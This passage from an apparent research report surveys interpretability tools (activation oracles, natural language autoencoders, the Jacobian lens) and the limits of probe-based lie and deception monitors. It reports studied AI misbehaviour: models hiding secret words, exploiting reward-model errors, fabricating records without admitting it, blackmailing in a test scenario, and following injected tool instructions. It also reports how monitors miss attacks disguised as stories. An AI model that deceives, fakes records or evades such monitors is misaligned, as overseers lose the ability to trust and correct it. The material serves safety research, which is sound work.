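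Activation verbalizers describe activations in words and are meant to answer open questions. Activation oracles answer a question about an activation, while natural language autoencoders describe it without being given a question. Verbalizers didn't help predict the effects of edited prompts in the CHIVE experiments, but they have other uses.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each open-weight oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights. Its prompt names a layer, shows one placeholder for each activation and ends with a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle never sees the text that produced the activations. After its second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the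 matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so activations from any layer arrive at a similar strength.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, a model was told to adopt some trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations alone. In the second, the oracle had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, it had to predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. More variety generally helped, and the full mixture gave the best results in ten of twelve comparisons.

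In the hardest tests, the oracle had to report information that appeared nowhere in the text. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B had each been fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On Llama models that secretly follow encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models.

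An oracle might reconstruct the input text and guess from that. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food or sport. The oracles for the open-weight models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, up from 5% without the training, and the one for Haiku answered 35% correctly. The oracles were reading something the models had learned, since the name alone did not contain the answers, but most of their answers were wrong.

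The oracles don't indicate which answers to trust, because they weren't trained to express doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later trained oracles for Opus 4.6 and found that simply rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. When they asked one oracle how a model had answered a request to bypass electronic locks, it made up a story about memorable brand names. An oracle can use cues in the question to make a plausible guess.

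### Blind spots in fine-tuned oracles

An auditor who suspects a particular model might train an oracle on that model's own activations, hoping to get a specialist. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can backfire. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on different versions. These are the results for models that gave hints about their word and had trained only on the word game:

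| The oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle's activations still contained the word, since a linear probe could identify it from them far more often than chance. Undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers also made the right answer more likely again. When the researchers tested a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" missed that word but gave "moon" a much higher probability, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

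One possible reason is that the hidden word was present throughout the oracle's training, whatever the question, so it never helped the oracle answer and the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, an oracle trained this way would be most likely to miss a secret or goal that is always active, which is what an auditor most wants to find. The evidence comes from one small model and five words. The differences were also smaller for models that refused to discuss their word, and all the oracles read those models less well.

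### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders for three Claude models. Each consists of two language models that start as copies of the target model:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers take its activation h at one position, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z, made up of a few short passages.
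3. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer that h came from, reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible on average.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn a higher reward.

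The researchers report how well this works as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing that average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing it gives a squared error of 0.5 for each activation. If the reconstructor instead returns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the squared error is 0.18 for each, and the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64.

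A verbalizer writes nonsense when it first receives an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read thousands of text fragments and summarised what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one broke off. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and joint training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

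The squared error doesn't require z to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the researchers penalise the verbalizer for drifting from its initial style. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly relying on what the sentences meant.

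The descriptions helped to solve the Russian puzzle. In one conversation they referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The model seemed to persistently represent the user as a non-native speaker of English. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. An oracle could have confirmed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker only if someone had thought to ask about this.

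### Editing a description

A correct description could still concern something that the model doesn't use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing descriptions. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which it usually completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results and used it to steer the model at the line break:

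h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When the steering strength α was high enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled.

A "mouse" direction might only make the word "mouse" more likely in any context. Another edit avoids this problem because it doesn't name the answer. In the earlier test where Opus 4.6 gave even numbers because of an implied reward, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state affects the choice but point out that the state could equally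 represent the task's instructions.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

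To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as aware if a second language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked the measure indirectly, by making three changes that should affect that belief and seeing whether the measure changed accordingly.

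They first compared tests with ordinary use. Only two of 50 internal coding sessions at Anthropic counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said that it was being tested. Next, they steered the model along a direction taken from prompts that told it it was being tested. Steering towards awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone with a puzzling lab sample. The measure fell or stayed the same every time, although several differences were within noise.

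These results make the measure useful for comparing tests, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test a fifth of the time, because the rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. On the blackmail test, it was even lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens were a small part of a very long response.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would have responded the same way. The steering result is somewhat at odds with this objection, since the steering direction came from telling the model about a test and had nothing to do with formatting. But a model can represent testing as a subject without concluding that it is being tested, as probably happened in the two coding sessions about evaluations.

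### The hidden-objective game

The model organism from Anthropic's auditing game offers a firmer check, because it is known to have the objective of exploiting errors in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the investigation to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the game. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits were documented flaws of reward models.

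With an autoencoder that describes activations in sentences, agents could win without any access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe where it didn't belong, and the descriptions then identified this as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the wider idea of reward-model bias. Agents with the descriptions were better at finding what the model's odd habits had in common, which the introspection adapter had never revealed, but they didn't find significantly more of the habits.

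The result depended on the layer. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for biases of reward models. Autoencoders that read the usual layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The descriptions added nothing when the agent could search the text from the first stage of the model's training, because the search turned up the incriminating documents almost at once.

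Training a new autoencoder for every model under investigation would take a lot of compute. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four open-weight models. The autoencoders also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of those models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same text and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This recovered the secret word from most of the models that hid one, and it worked best at positions before the user's message. On models trained to give dangerous advice, it did better than a method without access to activations but not as well as the best existing ways of comparing two models.

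### Knowledge a model cannot state

Descriptions can also reveal information that a model has extracted from a text but can't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a passage of prose was written, and the native language of a person writing in English. They worded each question in 32 ways and gave Qwen either the text or only descriptions of a few of its own activations from reading that text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

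Detecting such things helps a model predict the next word, but its training as an assistant probably never taught it to name them. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so descriptions of activations can add less. An auditor of a strong model would have to find other things that the model represents internally but can't put into words.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a record without admitting it. Descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". These would be useful evidence in an audit, since the model's reply doesn't show that the record was made up. However, the scores varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare autoencoders.

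### Invented details and cost

Descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens, so they read descriptions for repeated themes. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

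All of these checks concern claims about the text, which readers can compare with the original. That comparison cannot verify a claim that the model is planning to mislead its grader, and the verbalizer's error rate on such claims may be higher or lower.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by adding 50 steps of training in which another language model acted as a judge, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Accuracy improved substantially with little loss of the autoencoder's other abilities, except that it became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge could score only claims that it could compare with the text, so the training didn't directly teach the verbalizer to be accurate about the model's reasoning.

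The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Agents often produce longer ones, so an auditor has to choose which parts to read.

Averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average takes less compute than describing each one separately, but whether it works depends on what the auditor is looking for. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, a secret word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging over longer stretches diluted it. A made-up record left traces throughout the passage that contained it, so averaging made it easier to detect until the stretch became longer than the passage.

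### Reconstruction and truth

Training rewards descriptions for how well the activation can be reconstructed from them, whether or not they are true. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an activation that occurs around words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Its description mentions these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the words to recover the activation. Replacing the explanation with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the error only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction. A description can therefore identify an activation correctly and explain it wrongly without losing any reward.

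Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions to see how much each contributed to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth itself, and that true claims matter more because they are the closest on average. All the deleted claims concerned the text, so the experiment did not test explanations of what the model was doing.

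Training results support the worry that better reconstruction doesn't always make descriptions more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on every test rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. By step 500, reconstruction had improved further, but the descriptions had become worse at revealing when someone wrote a book and which method the model had used to solve a maths problem. The verbalizer may have dropped this information in favour of details that helped the reconstructor more. It kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts for most of the training, so no single stopping point was best for every test.

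In another of their tests, the question was whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done under other conditions, which would also explain CHIVE's null result.

Šekrst and Geld's argument shows that a high FVE is no evidence for the explanations, though not that they are usually wrong. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, as it did when the researchers found the faulty training data behind the Russian replies. Šekrst and Geld propose a routine test in which an auditor edits the explanatory part of a description, steers the model with the resulting difference, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The auditor can do this even when nobody knows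 the truth about the model. But a successful test can leave open whether the state is a belief or something else, as the edit from "reward" to "penalty" showed.

### Words the model is ready to say

A verbalizer can invent details because it is itself a language model. A method published in July 2026 does without one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper, introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they compute

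J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This matrix describes how a small change to the activation at position t shifts the last layer's activation at the same or a later position t′. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, so the matrix reflects what an activation generally leads the model to say rather than its effect in one context. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the model's final step to score every token in its vocabulary, and take the highest-scoring tokens as the reading.

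Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes asking Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in the lens, although neither the question nor the answer contains it. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, so it had been using the pattern that the lens detected.

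Most of what a model computes doesn't show up in the lens, which never captured more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Yet the part it captures largely determines what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. Changing only the part of a concept that the lens captures brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for changing the rest of the concept.

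They compare this part to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, discuss the comparison with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They see close parallels in function but also differences, such as the models' lack of the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind interpretability team, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

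Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to test evaluation awareness more directly. When Sonnet 4.5 read a blackmail scenario like the one with Kyle, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early on. The researchers removed the directions for these and similar words and ran the scenario again 180 times. The model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 runs, up from 0. This is stronger evidence than a description that mentions a test, because removing the representation changed what the model did. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on suspecting a test.

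Because the lens works with single tokens, its readings can be ambiguous. In one test, Opus 4.6 silently corrected a tool's wrong output, and "hiding" appeared in the lens before the tool had returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the instructions, which described the tool calls as private, though it could look like a plan to deceive. A single word doesn't show the model's attitude, which Chalmers also wants to read. A sentence from a verbalizer can state the attitude, but may get it wrong.

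The lens also misses work the model does automatically. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the part of the activations that the lens reads. Claude then named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues concede that sufficiently practised misbehaviour could bypass the lens in the same way. The lens might then show a plan the model was deliberating over but miss a harmful habit.

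## How accurate a reading has to be

How accurate a reading has to be depends on the base rate and on what someone will do with the answer. A description that contains an invented detail wastes little of an auditor's time, because testing a wrong lead may take only a few minutes. The same mistake matters much more if it leads a company to block a customer or release a dangerous model.

### A million transcripts

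Suppose a company runs a lie detector on a million transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. The detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, close to what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for their probes. It catches 95 of the deceptive transcripts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

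95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The same detector looks very different at other base rates:

| Deceptive transcripts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

The top row applies to researchers who test a detector on equal numbers of lies and honest answers. A much lower row probably applies to a company that monitors ordinary use, though nobody knows which one. For half of the flags to be right at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, roughly 105 times lower than in the example.

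Even if only one flagged transcript in 106 (0.9%) is deceptive, the flags can be accurate enough if people only use them to choose which transcripts to read. At five minutes per transcript, people would spend about nine hours to find each deceptive one, so the checking is worthwhile if finding one is worth more than that. A company might accept this for an agent with access to its servers, but not for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. If the company instead cut off every flagged conversation automatically, it would cut off 105 honest ones for each deceptive one.

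At this base rate, the company can't use the total number of flags to estimate how much deception there is, either. A million honest transcripts would produce 10,000 flags on average. If 100 of them were deceptive, the average would rise to 10,094, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 100. Counting works much better when deception is common. If the deceptive share rises from 5% to 10%, the flagged share rises from 5.7% to 10.4%, a difference that would be clear in a few thousand transcripts.

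### Adding a second check

Now the company passes every flagged transcript to a second check, which keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. On average, 85.5 true flags and 100 false ones remain, so about 46% of the remaining flags are right. Reviewers read about 185 transcripts instead of 10,094, but the company misses nine or ten more deceptive ones.

The same result comes from multiplying odds. Before any check, the odds that a transcript is deceptive are 1 to 9,999. Each check multiplies them by its true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate:

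(1 / 9,999) × (0.95 / 0.01) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 0.855

Odds of 0.855 to 1 are a probability of 46%. But this multiplication assumes that the two checks make independent errors, so that the second check is no more likely to wrongly flag an honest transcript that the detector wrongly flagged than any other honest transcript.

The second check is often more likely to flag an honest transcript if the detector has already flagged it, because both checks examine the same transcript and may respond to the same feature. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions often flag fiction, and a second probe trained on similar examples will probably do so too. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,999 false alarms are stories about liars. If the second check flags all of those stories and removes 99% of the other false alarms, about 1,090 false flags remain, and only 7% of the remaining flags are right. To find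 out how much the errors overlap, the company would have to test the second check on honest transcripts that the detector has already flagged, because a test on ordinary traffic would give the wrong false-alarm rate for these transcripts.

Agents create a different problem, because a monitor may check the same task many times. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out what happens to an honest task when each check has a 5% false-positive rate. With ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

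1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If a monitor checks each task 20 times and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will wrongly flag 64% of tasks, provided the errors are independent. If the same few tasks set off every check, it will wrongly flag only 5%. A company therefore can't tell from the error rate per step how many tasks its monitor will interrupt.

### Good rankings with useless thresholds

Most studies of probes report an AUROC, which averages over all possible thresholds. A company using a probe has to choose one threshold, and if deception is rare, it needs one that flags very few honest answers. For example, a probe might score 100 deceptive answers and 1,000 honest ones. Twenty of the honest answers are short stories about fraud, which score higher than every deceptive answer, and the other 980 score lower. Each deceptive answer outranks 980 of the 1,000 honest ones, so the AUROC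 is 0.98. But a threshold that flags 1% of the honest answers catches no deception, because the ten highest scores all belong to stories.

Gao found a real case of this with AgentDojo, a test in which an attacker hides instructions in the results that an agent's tools return. A probe read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B just after the model received such a result, and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's instructions. One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions in at least one of ten attempts. Gao tested only one small model and had planned for at least 40 such cases.

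A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how many cases a probe catches. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of Gemini agents working under pressure by replaying the records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and reading its activations. The probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false-positive rate, it caught 56.8% of the records containing falsification, but only 18.9% with the threshold set for 1%.

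For lies in particular, Al Zami and colleagues measured six detectors on the Liars' Bench datasets, with each threshold set on the honest answers in the same dataset. These are the largest average shares of lies that any of the six caught:

| Model | 1% of honest answers flagged | 10% of honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 78% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 23% | 59% |
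| Qwen2.5-72B | 3% | 17% |

No detector caught at least half of the lies on any model at a 1% false-positive rate, and these figures depend on labels that may be wrong. With the best detector on Llama, the company with a million transcripts would catch 47 deceptive ones and have 9,999 false alarms.

Other results are more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* compared probes with a language model, Kimi K3, at spotting sabotage by agents. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than Kimi K3 did. On the agent Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the lead was 25 to 28 percentage points. Gao also found that activations helped to identify high-stakes requests. At a threshold meant to allow at most 5% false alarms, a detector that used only the words of the request caught 38% of the high-stakes requests, and one that also used activations caught 64%.

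### Thresholds that fail on new cases

A common threshold is the detector score that only 1% of answers in ordinary chat exceed. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds this way and then applied them to the honest answers in Liars' Bench. On Llama, the thresholds flagged between 3% and 23% of these answers on average, depending on the detector. If the company's honest transcripts resembled these answers, it would have 30,000 to 230,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already found that honest answers in such settings score higher than answers in ordinary chat.

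A threshold set on some tasks in a benchmark can fail on other tasks in the same benchmark. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. The probe with the lowest rate gave 14 false alarms in 75 cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result that bad would have occurred about 0.2% of the time.

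Setting a strict threshold also takes many examples. Suppose a tester sets the threshold at the highest score among n independent honest cases. The chance that more than 5% of new honest cases will exceed it is at most 0.95ⁿ. For this chance to be no more than 5%, n has to be at least 59. The same calculation, which also gives the 3/n bound on rare habits, gives 299 cases for a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 30,000 for the 0.01% rate needed when deception is rare. Multiple readings from one task don't count as independent cases. On a test with web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent honest tasks, too few to support even a 10% limit, so the detector raised no alarms. A large enough sample limits only the false alarms, and only on cases like those in the sample. The tester has to measure separately how many lies the threshold misses.

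### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it processes a user's prompt, so they classify what the user wants, not whether the model is lying. Google DeepMind has since deployed such probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

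Because attacks are very rare, the researchers chose thresholds that would seldom flag ordinary users. In the total that they minimised, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. It also counted 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate security question, such as how a famous breach happened. They then tested each probe on prompts of kinds that it had not been tuned on. The table compares a plain linear probe, the probe they selected and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which read the prompt and gave a verdict:

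| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks disguised in a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

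The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt. The long prompts contained whole code repositories, often more than 900,000 tokens, so an attack of 100 tokens hardly affected the average. Using the highest score of any single token instead can cause false alarms, because longer prompts have more tokens that could trigger one. One such probe caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

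Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. The probe clears prompts with low scores and flags those with very high scores, and the language model classifies the rest. When 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either method alone, although the uncertainties were wide. A combination like this can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

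Probes can therefore be accurate enough, and use little enough compute, for live use when the target is well defined. Cybersecurity experts could label the short attacks by reading them, but people often can't tell from a transcript whether a model believed what it said. Lie detectors probably can't match these error rates without comparable labels. Even with good labels, the selected probe missed more than 40% of the attacks disguised as stories.

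### What different uses require

The costliest error is not the same for every use, and neither is the accuracy that current methods offer:

| Use | Costliest error | What current methods offer |
|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | Missing a lead, since false leads are cheap to test | Useful leads, such as the one to the faulty data behind Claude's Russian replies, mixed with invented details |
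| Auditing before release | Missing a serious flaw | Success in 36% of AuditBench audits by chat alone and up to 59% with the best tools, with ten guesses allowed |
| Live monitoring | False alarms, since nearly all transcripts are innocent | For lies, at most 47% caught at a 1% false-positive rate; better figures for cyberattack requests |
| Evidence that a model is safe | Missing deception, including kinds nobody has thought of | No measured miss rate for deception that nobody planted |
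| Signal in training | Missing a lie | In tests on small models, 35% of lies caught with almost no false alarms and 99.8% with 25%, on familiar examples |

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that the honesty of a model trained with a lie detector depended on the detector's accuracy.

Using a detector as evidence of safety is especially demanding, because the evidence is that no alarm went off. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive. A detector would raise an alarm on half of all deceptive models and on 1% of honest ones. If it raises no alarm, the probability of deception falls only to

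(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 5.3%

With a true-positive rate of 95%, it would fall to 0.6%. Running the weaker detector 20 times would make a miss extremely unlikely only if the misses were independent, and they may not be, because a detector may fail on a whole kind of lie. On Llama, an ordinary probe caught 28% of the lies on average over five datasets, but none of the 139 lies about whether the model knew the answers to hazardous questions, so repeating the test would not expose a model with that habit.

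### Weak and strong uses

The "weak hope" described by Cooney and colleagues is to use a lie detector as one tool among several. The strong use is to support confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model cooperates, and it requires much higher accuracy. On models trained to lie, the best detector in their study that didn't read written reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65. If such a detector is right about 65% of deceptive models and 65% of honest ones, an alarm raises the probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to 17%. Auditors could reasonably use that to decide which model to examine next. Raising the probability from 10% to 99% would take a true-positive rate about 900 times the false-positive rate, for example 90% against 0.1%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support the strong use.

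Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more hopeful about where the field is heading. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) set the company the goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer run, he wanted a kind of brain scan for models that would very probably find tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that attackers could exploit. He compared judging a model by its behaviour to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He would bet strongly that interpretability will become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but he worried that this could be too late if AI advances too fast.

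At the end of 2026, published detectors are well short of the 2027 goal for deception. Amodei's goal also covered other problems and required finding only most of them, so progress on one kind of flaw can't show whether Anthropic has met it. Amodei also expected developers to scan a model, correct it and scan it again, as doctors do with patients. A method that finds most flaws would be valuable for this even if it couldn't certify that none remained.

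Neel Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability can't reliably rule out deception. He accepts that a model can fake its behaviour more easily than its internal processes. But he thinks people who rely on this argument hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, whose best tools also have errors built in. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that any current method can achieve that for AI much more intelligent than people. When a reader cited the 95–99% detection rates reported by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, Nanda replied that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. He made an exception for breakthroughs by large numbers of AI researchers, which he didn't feel able to predict.

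Nanda proposes combining several imperfect methods, with interpretability adding a signal whose errors differ from those of the others. The calculation with two checks requires this difference. A probe that catches only half of the lies can still be worth running if it catches lies that a reader of the transcript would miss, but it adds much less if both fail on the same cases. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

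Another reader of his post objected that researchers might not need to understand a whole model. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could run only that part and leave out any deception in the rest. A critic replied that no explanation he knew of accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the small parts it was meant to explain. Nanda added that a superintelligent system might hide something in the part people thought they understood.

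The interpretability team that Nanda leads at Google DeepMind has changed its work along these lines. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team gave up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. It now tests its methods on proxy tasks, measurable problems chosen so that success would be real progress towards safer AI. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and turn to complicated ones only when those fail. One reason for the change was the team's work on sparse autoencoders in 2024, when it improved measures such as reconstruction error without learning how low the error needed to be for any practical purpose. In the team's tests, probes built on these autoencoders mostly did no better on unfamiliar data.

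The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda notes that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The direction only had to be accurate enough to change the model's behaviour and show that the 0% was misleading, and nobody had to judge correctly, for each transcript, whether the model suspected a test.

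Some researchers think this programme aims too low. One critic, commenting on the team's essay, argued that major discoveries usually come from curiosity and that nobody could have planned them around a practical payoff. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risk from AI without solving the whole problem.

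## What changes as models and workloads grow

Most published error rates for lie detectors come from fairly weak models, short conversations and a few thousand test cases. A company that runs AI agents may have much stronger models, tasks that last for hours and millions of transcripts to check. Each difference has its own effect on detection, and some make it easier.

### Longer tasks and more text

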